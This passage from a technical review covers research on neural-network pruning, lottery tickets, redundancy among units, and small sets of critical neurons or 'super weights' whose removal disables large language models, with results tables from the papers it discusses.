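Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, questioned whether the surviving weights had any special value. They took networks left by structured pruning, gave them new random weights and trained them from scratch. These networks did at least as well as the ones that kept their trained weights. One pruned version of ResNet-34 reached 72.6 percent on ImageNet after further training of its surviving weights, and 73.0 percent when trained from scratch for longer. Liu and colleagues concluded that pruning is mainly useful for finding a good architecture, such as the right number of feature maps in each layer.

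*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) disputes this, arguing that Liu and colleagues retrained the surviving weights with a poor learning rate. It reports that with a better one, keeping the trained weights works better than starting from scratch. Both papers compare trained weights with new random ones, so their disagreement isn't directly about tickets, whose weights go back to their initial values.

Training from scratch worked less well after unstructured pruning. With 40 percent of its convolutional weights left, ResNet-50 reached 76.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet after further training, but 74.9 percent when trained from scratch.

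Liu and colleagues also tested tickets directly. They pruned 95 percent of VGG-16's convolutional weights in one step and trained the rest on CIFAR-10 from either their original starting weights or new random ones:

| Learning rate | Original starting weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| 0.1 | 93.2% | 93.1% |

The original weights helped at the low learning rate. At the high rate, which gave better accuracy, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. After structured pruning, the original weights gave no advantage at either rate.

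Frankle and Carbin replied that a very large network can lose many weights before its starting values matter. They agreed that VGG-19, with 80 percent of its weights removed, could still match its original accuracy when retrained from new random values. But with more pruning, and with the gradual increase in learning rate, the original starting values did much better than new random ones. The two groups' results are compatible if the original values matter mainly when few weights remain and training is stable.

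### Returning to a solution that training has already found

Good starting values might help by making a small network easier to train in general, or by leading it back to one particular solution. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found evidence for the second explanation. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet while gradually pruning it to 20 percent of its weights. They then trained new networks with the pruned network's mask, starting from either rewound weights (which they still call tickets) or random ones, and counted how often each new network gave a different answer from the pruned network.

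| Networks with 20% of weights kept | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the pruned network's |
|---|---|---|
| The pruned network itself | 75.60% | – |
| Its mask, rewound weights | 75.73% | 9.4% |
| Its mask, random starting weights | 71.16% | 20.3% |
| Other networks, pruned separately | 75.65% | 16.2% |

After training, the tickets' weights were also about five times closer to the pruned network's weights than those of the networks with random starting weights were. Error didn't rise along the straight line from a trained ticket to the pruned network, but it did along the line from a network trained from random weights. Evci and colleagues concluded that tickets succeed by relearning the solution they came from.

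Five tickets also worked less well together than five separately pruned networks because the tickets' mistakes were too similar. Combining predictions raised accuracy to 76.27 percent for the tickets and 77.80 percent for the separately pruned networks.

This explanation could also account for earlier experiments, cited by Evci and colleagues, in which tickets still worked when their starting weights kept only their signs but failed when the weights were shuffled. Keeping only the signs might leave a ticket close enough to the old solution to return to it, while shuffling would move it too far away.

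Maene and colleagues tested the idea by preventing the network from returning. They added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ × average squared cosine similarity to each earlier solution

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The penalty's strength, λ, was just high enough to force each round of training towards a solution at right angles to all the earlier ones. With this penalty, the original starting weights did no better than random ones. When the penalty covered only the most recent solution, the network went back to the solution before that one.

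The penalty made no noticeable difference to networks with random starting weights. This is limited evidence that it doesn't harm training in general, because networks trained from random weights already end up nearly at right angles to the earlier solutions, so the penalty hardly applies to them. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of losing a known solution from the effect of being pushed away from wherever the starting weights would otherwise lead.

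If a ticket does relearn an old solution, the removed weights were important for finding it. Maene and colleagues argue that existing tickets couldn't have been found without training the full network first. Results from methods that choose the mask before training are consistent with this. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana note in *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) that these methods consistently do worse than iterative pruning when few weights remain, because a weight's importance at the start is a poor guide to its importance after training.

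A ticket also does not necessarily relearn the full network's solution. Evci and colleagues compared their tickets with a network that had already lost 80 percent of its weights. Maene and colleagues compared the solutions from successive rounds of pruning, and found that at medium levels of pruning the error stayed flat along the line between successive solutions. The error rose when few weights had been removed, where the comparison is closest to the full network, and again when very few weights remained. Successive solutions were still much more alike than solutions trained from random weights, but over many rounds a ticket could have moved some distance from the full network's solution.

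### Subnetworks that work without training

A network with random weights can even contain a subnetwork that performs well before any weight has changed. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found such subnetworks by training the mask instead of the weights. They gave every weight a score and used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. After each batch of images, they updated the scores:

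new score = old score − α × slope × (activation × weight)

Here α is the learning rate, the activation is the sending unit's output, and the slope is how fast the loss rises as the receiving unit's input increases. Suppose the slope is 2, the activation is 1 and the weight is −0.5. The connection then reduces the receiving unit's input by 0.5, which should reduce the loss, so the connection's score rises by α. The method also updates the scores of weights that are switched off, so they can be switched back on.

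On ImageNet, the best result came from a Wide ResNet-50 in which every weight in a layer had the same size and a random sign. A subnetwork with 30 percent of the weights, or 20.6 million, reached 73.3 percent accuracy. That matches a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights, but is well below the 78.1 percent of a fully trained Wide ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a sufficiently wide Conv-6 with half its weights switched off did as well as the same network with all its weights trained.

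Keeping 30 to 70 percent of the weights worked best, perhaps because there are more subnetworks of that size to choose from. There are 252 ways to keep five weights out of ten, but only ten ways to keep one. Although the weights are untrained, the mask is learned from the training images and their labels in much the same way as weights are in ordinary training.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved a theoretical version of this result, which is stronger than the original hypothesis because it needs no training of the weights. The target can be any network with l layers whose weights are below certain limits and whose units replace negative values with zero. A random network with 2l layers, if wide enough, will very probably contain a subnetwork whose output is within a chosen error ε of the target's for every input up to a fixed size. The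 required width grows only polynomially with the target's size and 1/ε. The subnetwork keeps as many weights as the target has, up to a constant factor.

The proof builds each target weight from pairs of random weights. To multiply an input x by 0.6, for example, the subnetwork needs two hidden units. One has an incoming weight of 0.75 and an outgoing weight of 0.8, so it contributes 0.6x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The other has weights of −0.75 and −0.8, and does the same when x is negative. Any given unit is unlikely to have random weights close to these values, but a wide layer has enough units to make a good match likely. Pruning then removes the other connections.

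This construction depends on removing individual weights. Malach and colleagues showed that removing whole units from a random network with one hidden layer is much less powerful. Removing units is equivalent to training only the last layer, and can't efficiently imitate even a single ordinary unit. They also showed that no efficient method can always find the best subnetwork, if some standard problems in computer science are as hard as they seem.

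The theorem limits what we can infer about a trained network from the fact that it contains a particular subnetwork. A large enough random network contains good subnetworks for every target of a given size, including tasks it was never trained on, but this doesn't mean that the random network already performs all of these tasks. A trained network may likewise contain a subnetwork that could perform a task in a way the full network doesn't.

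### One network, many tickets

A network often contains many small subnetworks that can learn its task, which makes it less plausible that the trained network relies on one in particular. Frankle and colleagues found that randomly chosen subnetworks of VGG-16 could come within 0.2 points of its full accuracy on CIFAR-10 as long as they kept more than 16.8 percent of its weights. Two random subnetworks of that size can have mostly different weights, so VGG-16 does not need to keep any particular set. ResNet-20 is much smaller, with 274,000 weights instead of 14.7 million, and its random subnetworks matched the full network only when they kept more than 80 percent. Below these levels, only subnetworks chosen by magnitude pruning matched the full network, and they also failed once enough weights were removed.

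*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reports a similar comparison for the language model BERT. Its tickets start from weights that BERT had learned from a large body of text, so the experiments test whether a subnetwork can learn a new task, not whether it can learn language from scratch. For each of ten tasks, the researchers compared a mask found by pruning on that task with one found by pruning on BERT's original task of filling in missing words.

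| Task (share of weights kept) | Full BERT | Mask from this task | Mask from missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (30%) | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Do two questions mean the same thing? (10%) | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.5 |
| Answer questions about a passage (60%) | 88.1 | 87.7 | 87.8 |

The missing-word mask produced winning tickets for five of the ten tasks, even at the highest level of pruning that still allowed a winning ticket for each. But the two masks may share many weights, so this is weaker evidence for separate tickets than the random subnetworks of VGG-16.

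Which weights a network can lose also depends on how much data it trains on. Tscheschner and colleagues studied image classifiers trained with active learning, where people label a few more images in each round and the network then retrains from its starting weights. They pruned the network after each round, but switched some randomly chosen weights back on before the next. They report that the pruned networks matched full ones with as little as 5 percent of their weights. Each network gets some further training after its last pruning, so these aren't strictly winning tickets.

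A mask that was found once and kept for the remaining rounds became less suitable as the number of labeled images grew. A weight that a network doesn't need when it learns from a small set of images may be useful when it learns from a larger one.

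## Are the removable parts copies, unused capacity or many small votes?

Lottery-ticket experiments retrain the weights that remain after pruning, so they can't show whether the removable units of a trained network were copies, unused capacity or many small votes. Other researchers have found all three by comparing the information that different units carry, or by removing chosen combinations of units without retraining. In the clearest cases, the redundancy is in groups of units with overlapping functions rather than in exact copies of single units.

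### A duplicate isn't always a spare

Researchers can look for copies by recording activations and finding units that always respond alike. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) showed in *Frivolous Units* why this isn't enough. They call a unit *prunable* if removing it hardly changes the network's answers, and *redundant* if a weighted sum of other units in its layer reproduces its activation.

They proved by constructing examples that a unit can have either property without the other. In a small version of their argument, a network's last hidden layer has one unit, whose activation u is also the network's output. The table shows three ways to add a second unit without changing the output.

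| Activation of the second unit | Outgoing weights of the two units | Is the second unit redundant? | Output without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 and 0 | Yes | u |
| v, unrelated to u | 1 and 0 | No | u |
| u | 50.5 and −49.5 | Yes | 50.5u |

In the first two rows, the network doesn't use the second unit, whatever it responds to. In the third row, the second unit is an exact duplicate of the first, but the network depends on both because their large weights almost cancel. An engineer could delete the duplicate and change the first unit's weight to 1, but ablating the duplicate alone would correctly show that this network depends on it.

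To see how often trained networks have such units, Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the usual number of units per layer. They measured prunability by ablating random sets of units and estimating what share could be removed before the network's answer changed on 20 percent of the test images. In convolutional layers, they ablated each position of a feature map separately. They measured redundancy by counting the directions needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in a layer's activations. By this measure, a layer of 100 units that needs only 60 directions has 40 redundant units.

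With two exceptions, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units and the number of redundant ones. The number of remaining units also increased, but more slowly. For example, if a layer grows from 100 units to 200 and its redundant units increase from 40 to 88, its non-redundant units still increase from 60 to 112. A wider network can therefore have a larger share of redundant units and still use some of the extra width.

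Whether the extra units are copies may depend on the starting weights, even for one architecture and one dataset. Two sets of AlexNets differed only in how widely their random starting weights varied, and both kept their accuracy as they got wider. In one set, the wider networks tolerated much more random ablation, but their units became only slightly more alike. In the other set, the units became much more alike, but tolerance of ablation increased by less.

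Networks trained to memorize random labels developed spare units too, so spare units aren't a sign that a network has generalized. At least for networks this wide, the result also weakens the argument, from the 2018 work on single directions, that memorizing uses up a network's capacity.

However, a prunable unit isn't necessarily unused. A random ablation test that allows up to a fifth of the answers to change will count unused units, interchangeable copies and units that cast small votes all as prunable. Measuring redundancy as well narrows this down a little, because a unit that is prunable but not redundant can't be a copy of other units in its layer, though it could be unused or cast a small vote.

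### Groups that carry the same information

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found something closer to true copies, but among groups of units rather than single units. They took wide image classifiers, kept a random group of units in the last hidden layer and set the layer's other units to zero. They did not retrain the network, so each group kept its existing outgoing weights. They tried 500 random groups of each size.

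Once a group was larger than a critical size, its test error followed a simple rule:

error of a group of n units − lowest error ∝ 1/√n

The lowest error here is that of 20 of the widest networks combined. According to this rule, if a group of 128 units has an error 2 points above the lowest, a group of 512 will be 1 point above it. Averaging repeated measurements reduces error in the same way when their random errors are independent. This suggests that all sufficiently large groups estimate the same features of the image and differ only by noise.

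Two further tests supported this. Groups above the critical size still classified almost all the training images correctly. Weighted sums of their activations also reconstructed the whole layer's activations almost perfectly. The small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between units, as noise would be. If a group had lacked some feature of the images, the errors would have tended to be correlated across the units that respond to that feature.

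| Task | Units in the layer | Critical group size | Groups that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a handwritten digit odd or even? | 512 | About 50 | About 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 512 | About 100 | About 5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1,024 | About 200 | About 5 |

Doimo and colleagues call these groups *clones*, but the single units in them don't have to be copies of other units. Because the groups are random, no particular unit makes up for one that is removed. Removing a unit is harmless because the remaining units together still carry the same information. The clones also work as votes, since the output layer adds them together and this averages out some of their noise. A network that loses half of this layer may therefore still classify its training images correctly but do slightly worse on new ones.

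Clones appeared only in networks that were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and that reached zero training error. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, the error no longer followed the rule and the reconstruction errors stayed correlated. With weight decay, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and the larger groups did so on their own over the next 20 passes.

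ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet did not meet this second condition. Even the widest, with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, got about 8 percent of its training images wrong. It showed no sign of clones, and a random half of that layer could not reconstruct all the important variation in the whole layer. When the rest of a CIFAR-10 network was too narrow to fit the training data, widening only the last layer did not reduce the network's test error.

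Casper and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay, dropout and data augmentation had only modest effects on the number of prunable and redundant units. The two results may be compatible because clones have to pass a stricter test. Casper and colleagues ignored the last 5 percent of the variation in each layer, while Doimo and colleagues also checked whether what a group fails to reproduce is just noise. A network trained without weight decay might therefore have many overlapping units and still lose something useful whenever a group is removed. Neither paper reports applying both tests to the same networks, so this is only a possible explanation.

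### When almost any subset will do

A layer can also hold the information for a task in so many places that almost any random subset of its units is enough. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested this with 30 networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They kept a random subset of the units in the layer before the output and trained a new output layer, called a *linear probe*, to use them for a different task. With 20 percent of the 2,048 units in that layer of ResNet-50, the probe came within 5 percent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different random subsets of the same size gave almost the same accuracy.

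The table shows what share of a layer's units, picked at random, was enough to reach 90 percent of the full layer's accuracy. The last network is a transformer that classifies images.

| Network (units in the layer) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pet breeds (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (4,096) | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (2,048) | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
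| ResNet-18 (512) | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| ViT S-16 (384) | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

For CIFAR-10, these shares come to between about 100 and 200 units in every network, so the wider layers have more removable units. The pattern doesn't hold for flowers, where ResNet-50 needs about 1,640 units and ResNet-18 about 260. Within one architecture, though, redundancy does depend on width. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with narrower final layers, the redundancy gradually disappeared, and a version with only eight units needed nearly all of them.

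They also looked into why random subsets work so well. A probe trained on a random subset of more than about 20 percent of the units did roughly as well as one trained on the same number of *principal components*, the directions along which the layer's activations vary most. Probes trained on random mixtures of all the units did worse than probes trained on random units. A random subset of units therefore seems to capture unusually well what the layer contains. Single units and random mixtures also behaved differently in the ablation tests by Zhou and colleagues.

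However, these experiments show only that the information is available, not that the network uses it redundantly. Training a new probe gives the surviving units new outgoing weights, which is a mild form of the retraining that makes pruning results hard to interpret. The task also changes, and networks trained to tell apart 1,000 kinds of object probably carry a lot of information that isn't needed to tell apart ten. This would explain why a ResNet-50 can look highly redundant when probed on CIFAR-10, while the ResNet-50s that Doimo and colleagues tested on ImageNet had no clones.

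Nanda and colleagues expected dropout to spread information more widely, but networks trained with dropout rates from 10 to 80 percent were about equally redundant by their measure. This is compatible with Morcos and colleagues' finding that dropout can make a network less reliant on particular units, because that reliance depends on the network's own outgoing weights, which Nanda and colleagues' probe replaces.

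As subsets got smaller, accuracy fell mostly in a few classes, which average accuracy again did not show.

### Votes with different content

Removing a single unit can also do little harm when units carry different information, as long as their contributions add up to a clear answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found this in language models completing prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Most of its results are for Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

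Nikankin and colleagues found that many neurons in the model's middle and later layers respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One neuron, for example, is strongly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls in a particular range. No such neuron computes the answer alone. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", meaning a set of rough rules.

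A made-up example shows how rough rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The correct answer, 158, gets a total of 3, and no other number gets more than 2. Removing the third neuron leaves 158 tied with 168 and 178, and removing the first instead leaves it tied with 8, 38, 68 and many others. Unlike ten neurons that all raise the logit of "cat", these three are not interchangeable. A model can lose a neuron like this and still answer correctly only if the remaining neurons give the right answer the highest total.

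To find the neurons involved, Nikankin and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a different arithmetic prompt and measured how much the model's answer changed. For each operation, such as subtraction, they then left the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers unchanged and fixed the others in those layers at their mean activations. The 3,200 unchanged neurons, about 1.5 percent of the total in those layers, were enough to keep the correct answer's logit close to the highest. An automated procedure matched 91 percent of them to at least one rule from a list the researchers had written after inspecting the neurons' activations.

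Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules combine as votes. In the first, the researchers zeroed all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on prompts where that rule applied, and generally fell less on other prompts. The remaining rules still supported most of the answers. In the second, the researchers ablated neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular prompt at once. Accuracy fell much further than in the first experiment, and much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

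These results fit the explanation of many small votes better than copies or unused capacity. The neurons are also somewhat specialized, since each matters only for prompts that fit its rule. Overall accuracy on arithmetic would therefore understate how much a particular sum depends on them, just as accuracy over all scenes understated the bed unit's importance for bedrooms.

The model's mistakes are less well explained. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the prompts it got wrong matched more neurons on average than the prompts it got right, so a shortage of matching neurons doesn't seem to explain the errors. Those neurons did add slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit, as expected in a close vote, but the difference was small.

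### Six neurons that follow "an"

Researchers can test every combination of units in a small enough group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) does this for six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. When a text ends in "an", these neurons help the model choose a next word that starts with a vowel.

The researchers did not set out to look for this rule. They ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and gave each neuron a score at the last token of each prompt:

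score = |activation × slope|

The slope is how fast the logarithm of the top prediction's probability changes with the neuron's activation. The score quickly estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. It uses the same kind of approximation as the 1990 pruning formula, but keeps the slope and ignores the curvature.

They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt and linked pairs that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the network of links into tightly connected groups, or *communities*. Seventeen neurons scored highly on more than a fifth of all prompts. The researchers treated these "always on" neurons separately and left them active in the sufficiency tests.

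Appearing together doesn't show that neurons work together, so Shilov and colleagues tested each community by ablation on new prompts. They measured the effect with *KL divergence*, which shows how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w)/q(w))

The sum is over every possible next token w, where p(w) is the token's probability in the intact model and q(w) is its probability after the ablation. KL is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the intact model is certain of the next token, a KL of 0.2 means the ablation lowered that token's probability to 82 percent, a KL of 0.7 means 50 percent, and a KL of 4.6 means 1 percent.

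A community had to meet three conditions to pass on a given prompt. Removing it had to raise KL to at least 0.7. Keeping it and removing the other neurons in the same layers had to leave KL at 0.2 or less. Removing the community and those other neurons together had to raise KL to at least 0.7, because otherwise any group would look sufficient in layers that the prediction didn't need. The tests removed only neurons in the fully connected parts of the chosen layers and left the attention heads and other layers intact.

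The "an" community has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Together, these layers contain 86,016 neurons, four of which are always on. The table gives the results for 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an".

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL |
|---|---|
| Six random neurons | Near 0 for most prompts |
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
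| All except the six community neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

For example, the intact model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the six neurons "crucial" becomes more likely. Some prompts are unaffected because the expression is so common that the model can predict the next word without these neurons, as in "to give you an example". Removing only the six neurons does more damage than removing them along with tens of thousands of others. The other neurons may make words that fit the meaning but start with a consonant more likely, though Shilov and colleagues did not test this.

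### All 64 combinations

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts for which the community had passed. They first set every other neuron in the six layers to zero, except the always-on ones, so that no other neuron in those layers could compensate for a missing member. The table shows the most informative combinations.

| Community neurons removed | Neurons left | Mean KL |
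|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.06 |
| Any one | 5 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 3 | 2.20 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 2 | 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 12 | 2 | About 0.2 |
| All except layer 14 | 1 | 0.68 |
| All six | 0 | 4.56 |

All six neurons would have looked unimportant if the experimenters had removed only one at a time. But removing all six together raises KL to 4.56, so they can't all be unused. Removing just the neurons in layers 5 and 14 raises KL only to 0.65, so the other four must contribute too. If those two neurons were a pair of copies, either would work equally well alone, and removing both would do about as much damage as removing all six.

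The six neurons also contribute unequally. The layer-14 neuron alone does about as well as the four that remain when it and the layer-5 neuron are removed. It is clearly the strongest, yet removing it alone has little effect on the network, and the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can perform most of the group's function without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another.

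These experiments don't fully explain how the six neurons interact, because they measure only the final prediction. A neuron in layer 5 could add directly to the model's final choice, or it could act by changing the activations of the neurons in layers 12 to 14, and both could give the same KL values. Shilov and colleagues expect some communities to carry out a series of steps and others to repeatedly reinforce the same direction across several layers.

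Not every community has this redundancy. Another one, with seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In one example, a prompt mentions malware disguised as "Delta.exe", and the intact model later repeats "Delta". Without the seven neurons, it predicts the generic word "location". When the researchers kept only this community in its layers and then removed a single neuron from layer 23, mean KL rose from 0.05 to 7.37. Losing all six "an" neurons did less damage, although the two communities' KL values come from different prompts. The other six copying neurons can't replace the missing one. In the intact model, neurons outside the community might partly make up for its loss, but this test had switched off those in the same layers.

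A network can also compensate for damage in ways that play little part in its normal operation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured what each later layer added to the logit of the original top prediction. In some cases, a later attention layer added more than before, and late fully connected layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the loss. For example, removing a layer that normally adds 2 to the logit might lower the final logit by only 0.6, so measuring only the output would badly underestimate the layer's normal contribution. The model had trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary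 for this effect. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighboring layers partly cancel each other's contributions even in undamaged models from five of the seven families they tested. Some of the apparent repair may therefore just be the loss of this normal cancellation.

### How much of a language model do small groups explain?

The "an" rule is unusually simple, so it may not be typical of the model. Shilov and colleagues tested their communities, each with at most 128 neurons, on about nine million new prompts. For 10.3 percent of the prompts, a community passed all the tests in at least one layer. A single community accounted for the contribution of at least four layers for 8.7 percent of prompts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3 percent. Communities of 16 neurons or fewer covered about 6.7 percent of prompts in at least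 one layer.

Some groups will pass by luck, because the researchers tried thousands of communities and many combinations of layers for each. To estimate how often this happens, they shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each group's size and the layers it spans. In a smaller experiment that treated both sets the same way, the real groups covered 9.94 percent of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91 percent. Some shuffled groups may pass because certain predictions depend heavily on one strong neuron, which would help any group that contains it.

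Even a prompt that counts as covered is only partly explained, because passing in one layer means only that a few neurons can replace the rest of that layer's fully connected part while every other layer runs as usual. One community of eight neurons passes in two layers on a range of addition prompts. Nikankin and colleagues kept 3,200 neurons for each operation, but those had to replace the rest of 16 layers at once, so the two results don't conflict.

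Coverage also depends on which behaviors are common in the test prompts. A language model sorted the communities by what they seemed to do, though its labels are rough and may contain mistakes. Communities that complete common phrases, such as "each other", made up 42 percent of those it classified. Grammar communities made up 3 percent of communities but 15 percent of the prompts that communities covered, because a rule such as the one for "an" applies to many sentences.

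The remaining nine-tenths of prompts may depend on larger groups, but the method could also have missed small ones. It examines only the last token of each prompt, so it can't find a group whose neurons act at different positions. The algorithm also assigns each neuron to only one community at a time, so it could separate neurons that work together if one of them has several functions. Repeating the search with coarser and finer divisions helped with this, raising coverage from 5.7 percent for the best single division to 10.3 percent for six combined. Eight more divisions added less than 0.1 percentage points, so further gains would probably require a different method or different data.

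## Why can removing a few units still disable a large language model?

Researchers have found single weights and tiny groups of units that a language model needs for almost every input, and removing them makes it write gibberish. By contrast, a model can lose half of its weights and still write fluent text, and the neurons behind a rule such as using "an" before a vowel matter only when the rule applies. Random ablation rarely hits the essential parts because there are so few of them. Removing them probably does so much damage because the rest of the network needs them to work normally, not because they store what the model knows.

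### One weight in Llama-7B

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, stops working if one particular weight is removed. The paper calls this a *super weight*. It is in the fully connected part of an early layer, which computes the activations of 11,008 units and then combines them into 4,096 outputs using a matrix called the *down projection*. The super weight is the entry in this matrix that connects one particular unit to one particular output.

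As a control, they kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 other largest weights, some of which were larger than the super weight.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Removing the super weight raised perplexity by a factor of about 200, and by about 100 on a set of web text, though the increase is given as three orders of magnitude in the paper's abstract. When the prompt was "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9 percent.

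Yu and colleagues list between one and six super weights in each of the other models they examined, always in a down projection and usually in an early layer. To find a super weight, they run a single prompt and look for a down projection with one exceptionally large input and one exceptionally large output. The super weight is the weight connecting them. Later fine-tuning doesn't seem to change its position.

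Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed the two largest down-projection weights, which had no effect. They concluded that not all language models have this weakness. But they chose those weights by size alone, which is a poor guide, so the five models may have super weights elsewhere.

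### Three neurons in a 72-billion-weight model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons in 21 language models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Run a 30-token text through the model and record every neuron's activation.
2. Add random noise to the model's internal representation of the text 100 times, and rank the neurons by how much their activations change on average.
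3. Set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until perplexity is at least ten times its normal value.

Removing only three neurons from Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,400, and the model scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Removing three neurons from Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. Guessing evenly among all of Gemma's possible tokens would give a perplexity of about 256,000. The damaged model did much worse than such guessing because it gave the correct tokens almost no probability.

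Other models were less fragile. Qwen2.5-32B lost 45 neurons before it reached the tenfold threshold, and its perplexity rose only from 7 to 101. Even removing 1,000 neurons didn't raise its perplexity a hundredfold.

Qin and colleagues use "neuron" to mean an output of any of a layer's weight matrices, whereas earlier sections used it only for the units in the middle of a layer's fully connected part. Most of the critical neurons are outputs of down projections. The paper reports that the 72-billion-weight model has over 1.1 billion neurons, but doesn't explain this total. Judging by the sizes of its layers, the model's matrices have only about 7 million outputs. The paper may have counted each output once for every token in a text, which would make the critical neurons look more than a hundred times rarer than they are.

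In two smaller models, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons. Removing any one of them raised Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. As with the six "an" neurons, testing one neuron at a time would have missed the group's importance, though this group affects everything the model writes.

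The same method found 11 critical neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the five models that Subramanian and colleagues had failed to damage. Removing these neurons raised the model's perplexity from 12 to about 400. The model therefore has a weakness similar to a super weight, though this result doesn't prove that it has a super weight.

### Models that describe images

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tested two models that combine an image-processing network with a language model. They asked each model to describe pictures from ten categories, such as dogs and trains, and removed neurons in order of estimated importance. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity rose at least tenfold in one step and its CLIP score, a standard measure of how well a description matches a picture, fell to 22 or less, which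 is about the level of a random pairing.

| Neurons removed from | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Down projections | 4 | 1,000 to 14,400 |
| Gate projections (an earlier step in the same layers) | 5 | 1,200 to 10,600 |

The ranges for InstructBLIP cover the ten picture categories, while LLaVA collapsed after losing the same few neurons in every category. Removing the same number of randomly chosen noncritical neurons had a negligible effect on either model. Damage to the image-processing parts had a different kind of effect. LLaVA's descriptions stopped matching the pictures only after it lost 17 to 30 percent of the neurons in its image encoder, and even then its perplexity rose by no more than a factor of about four.

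InstructBLIP may be less robust than these numbers suggest. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by the size of their activations, but for InstructBLIP they multiplied that size by how strongly each neuron affects the loss, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Removing one weight can disable Llama-7B, and InstructBLIP's language model is a fine-tuned version of it, so a much smaller fatal set probably exists. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their sets may not be the smallest.

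### What very large activations do

Super weights matter at least partly because they create enormous activations, which Sun and colleagues had described earlier in 2024 as *massive activations*. According to Yu and colleagues, that work found that a handful of activations are far larger than the rest and stay at the same position and nearly the same size whatever the input. Yu and colleagues found that in Llama-7B the massive activation first appears immediately after the super weight and shrinks by 75 percent when that weight is removed. The shortcuts around each layer carry the activation through the rest of the network.

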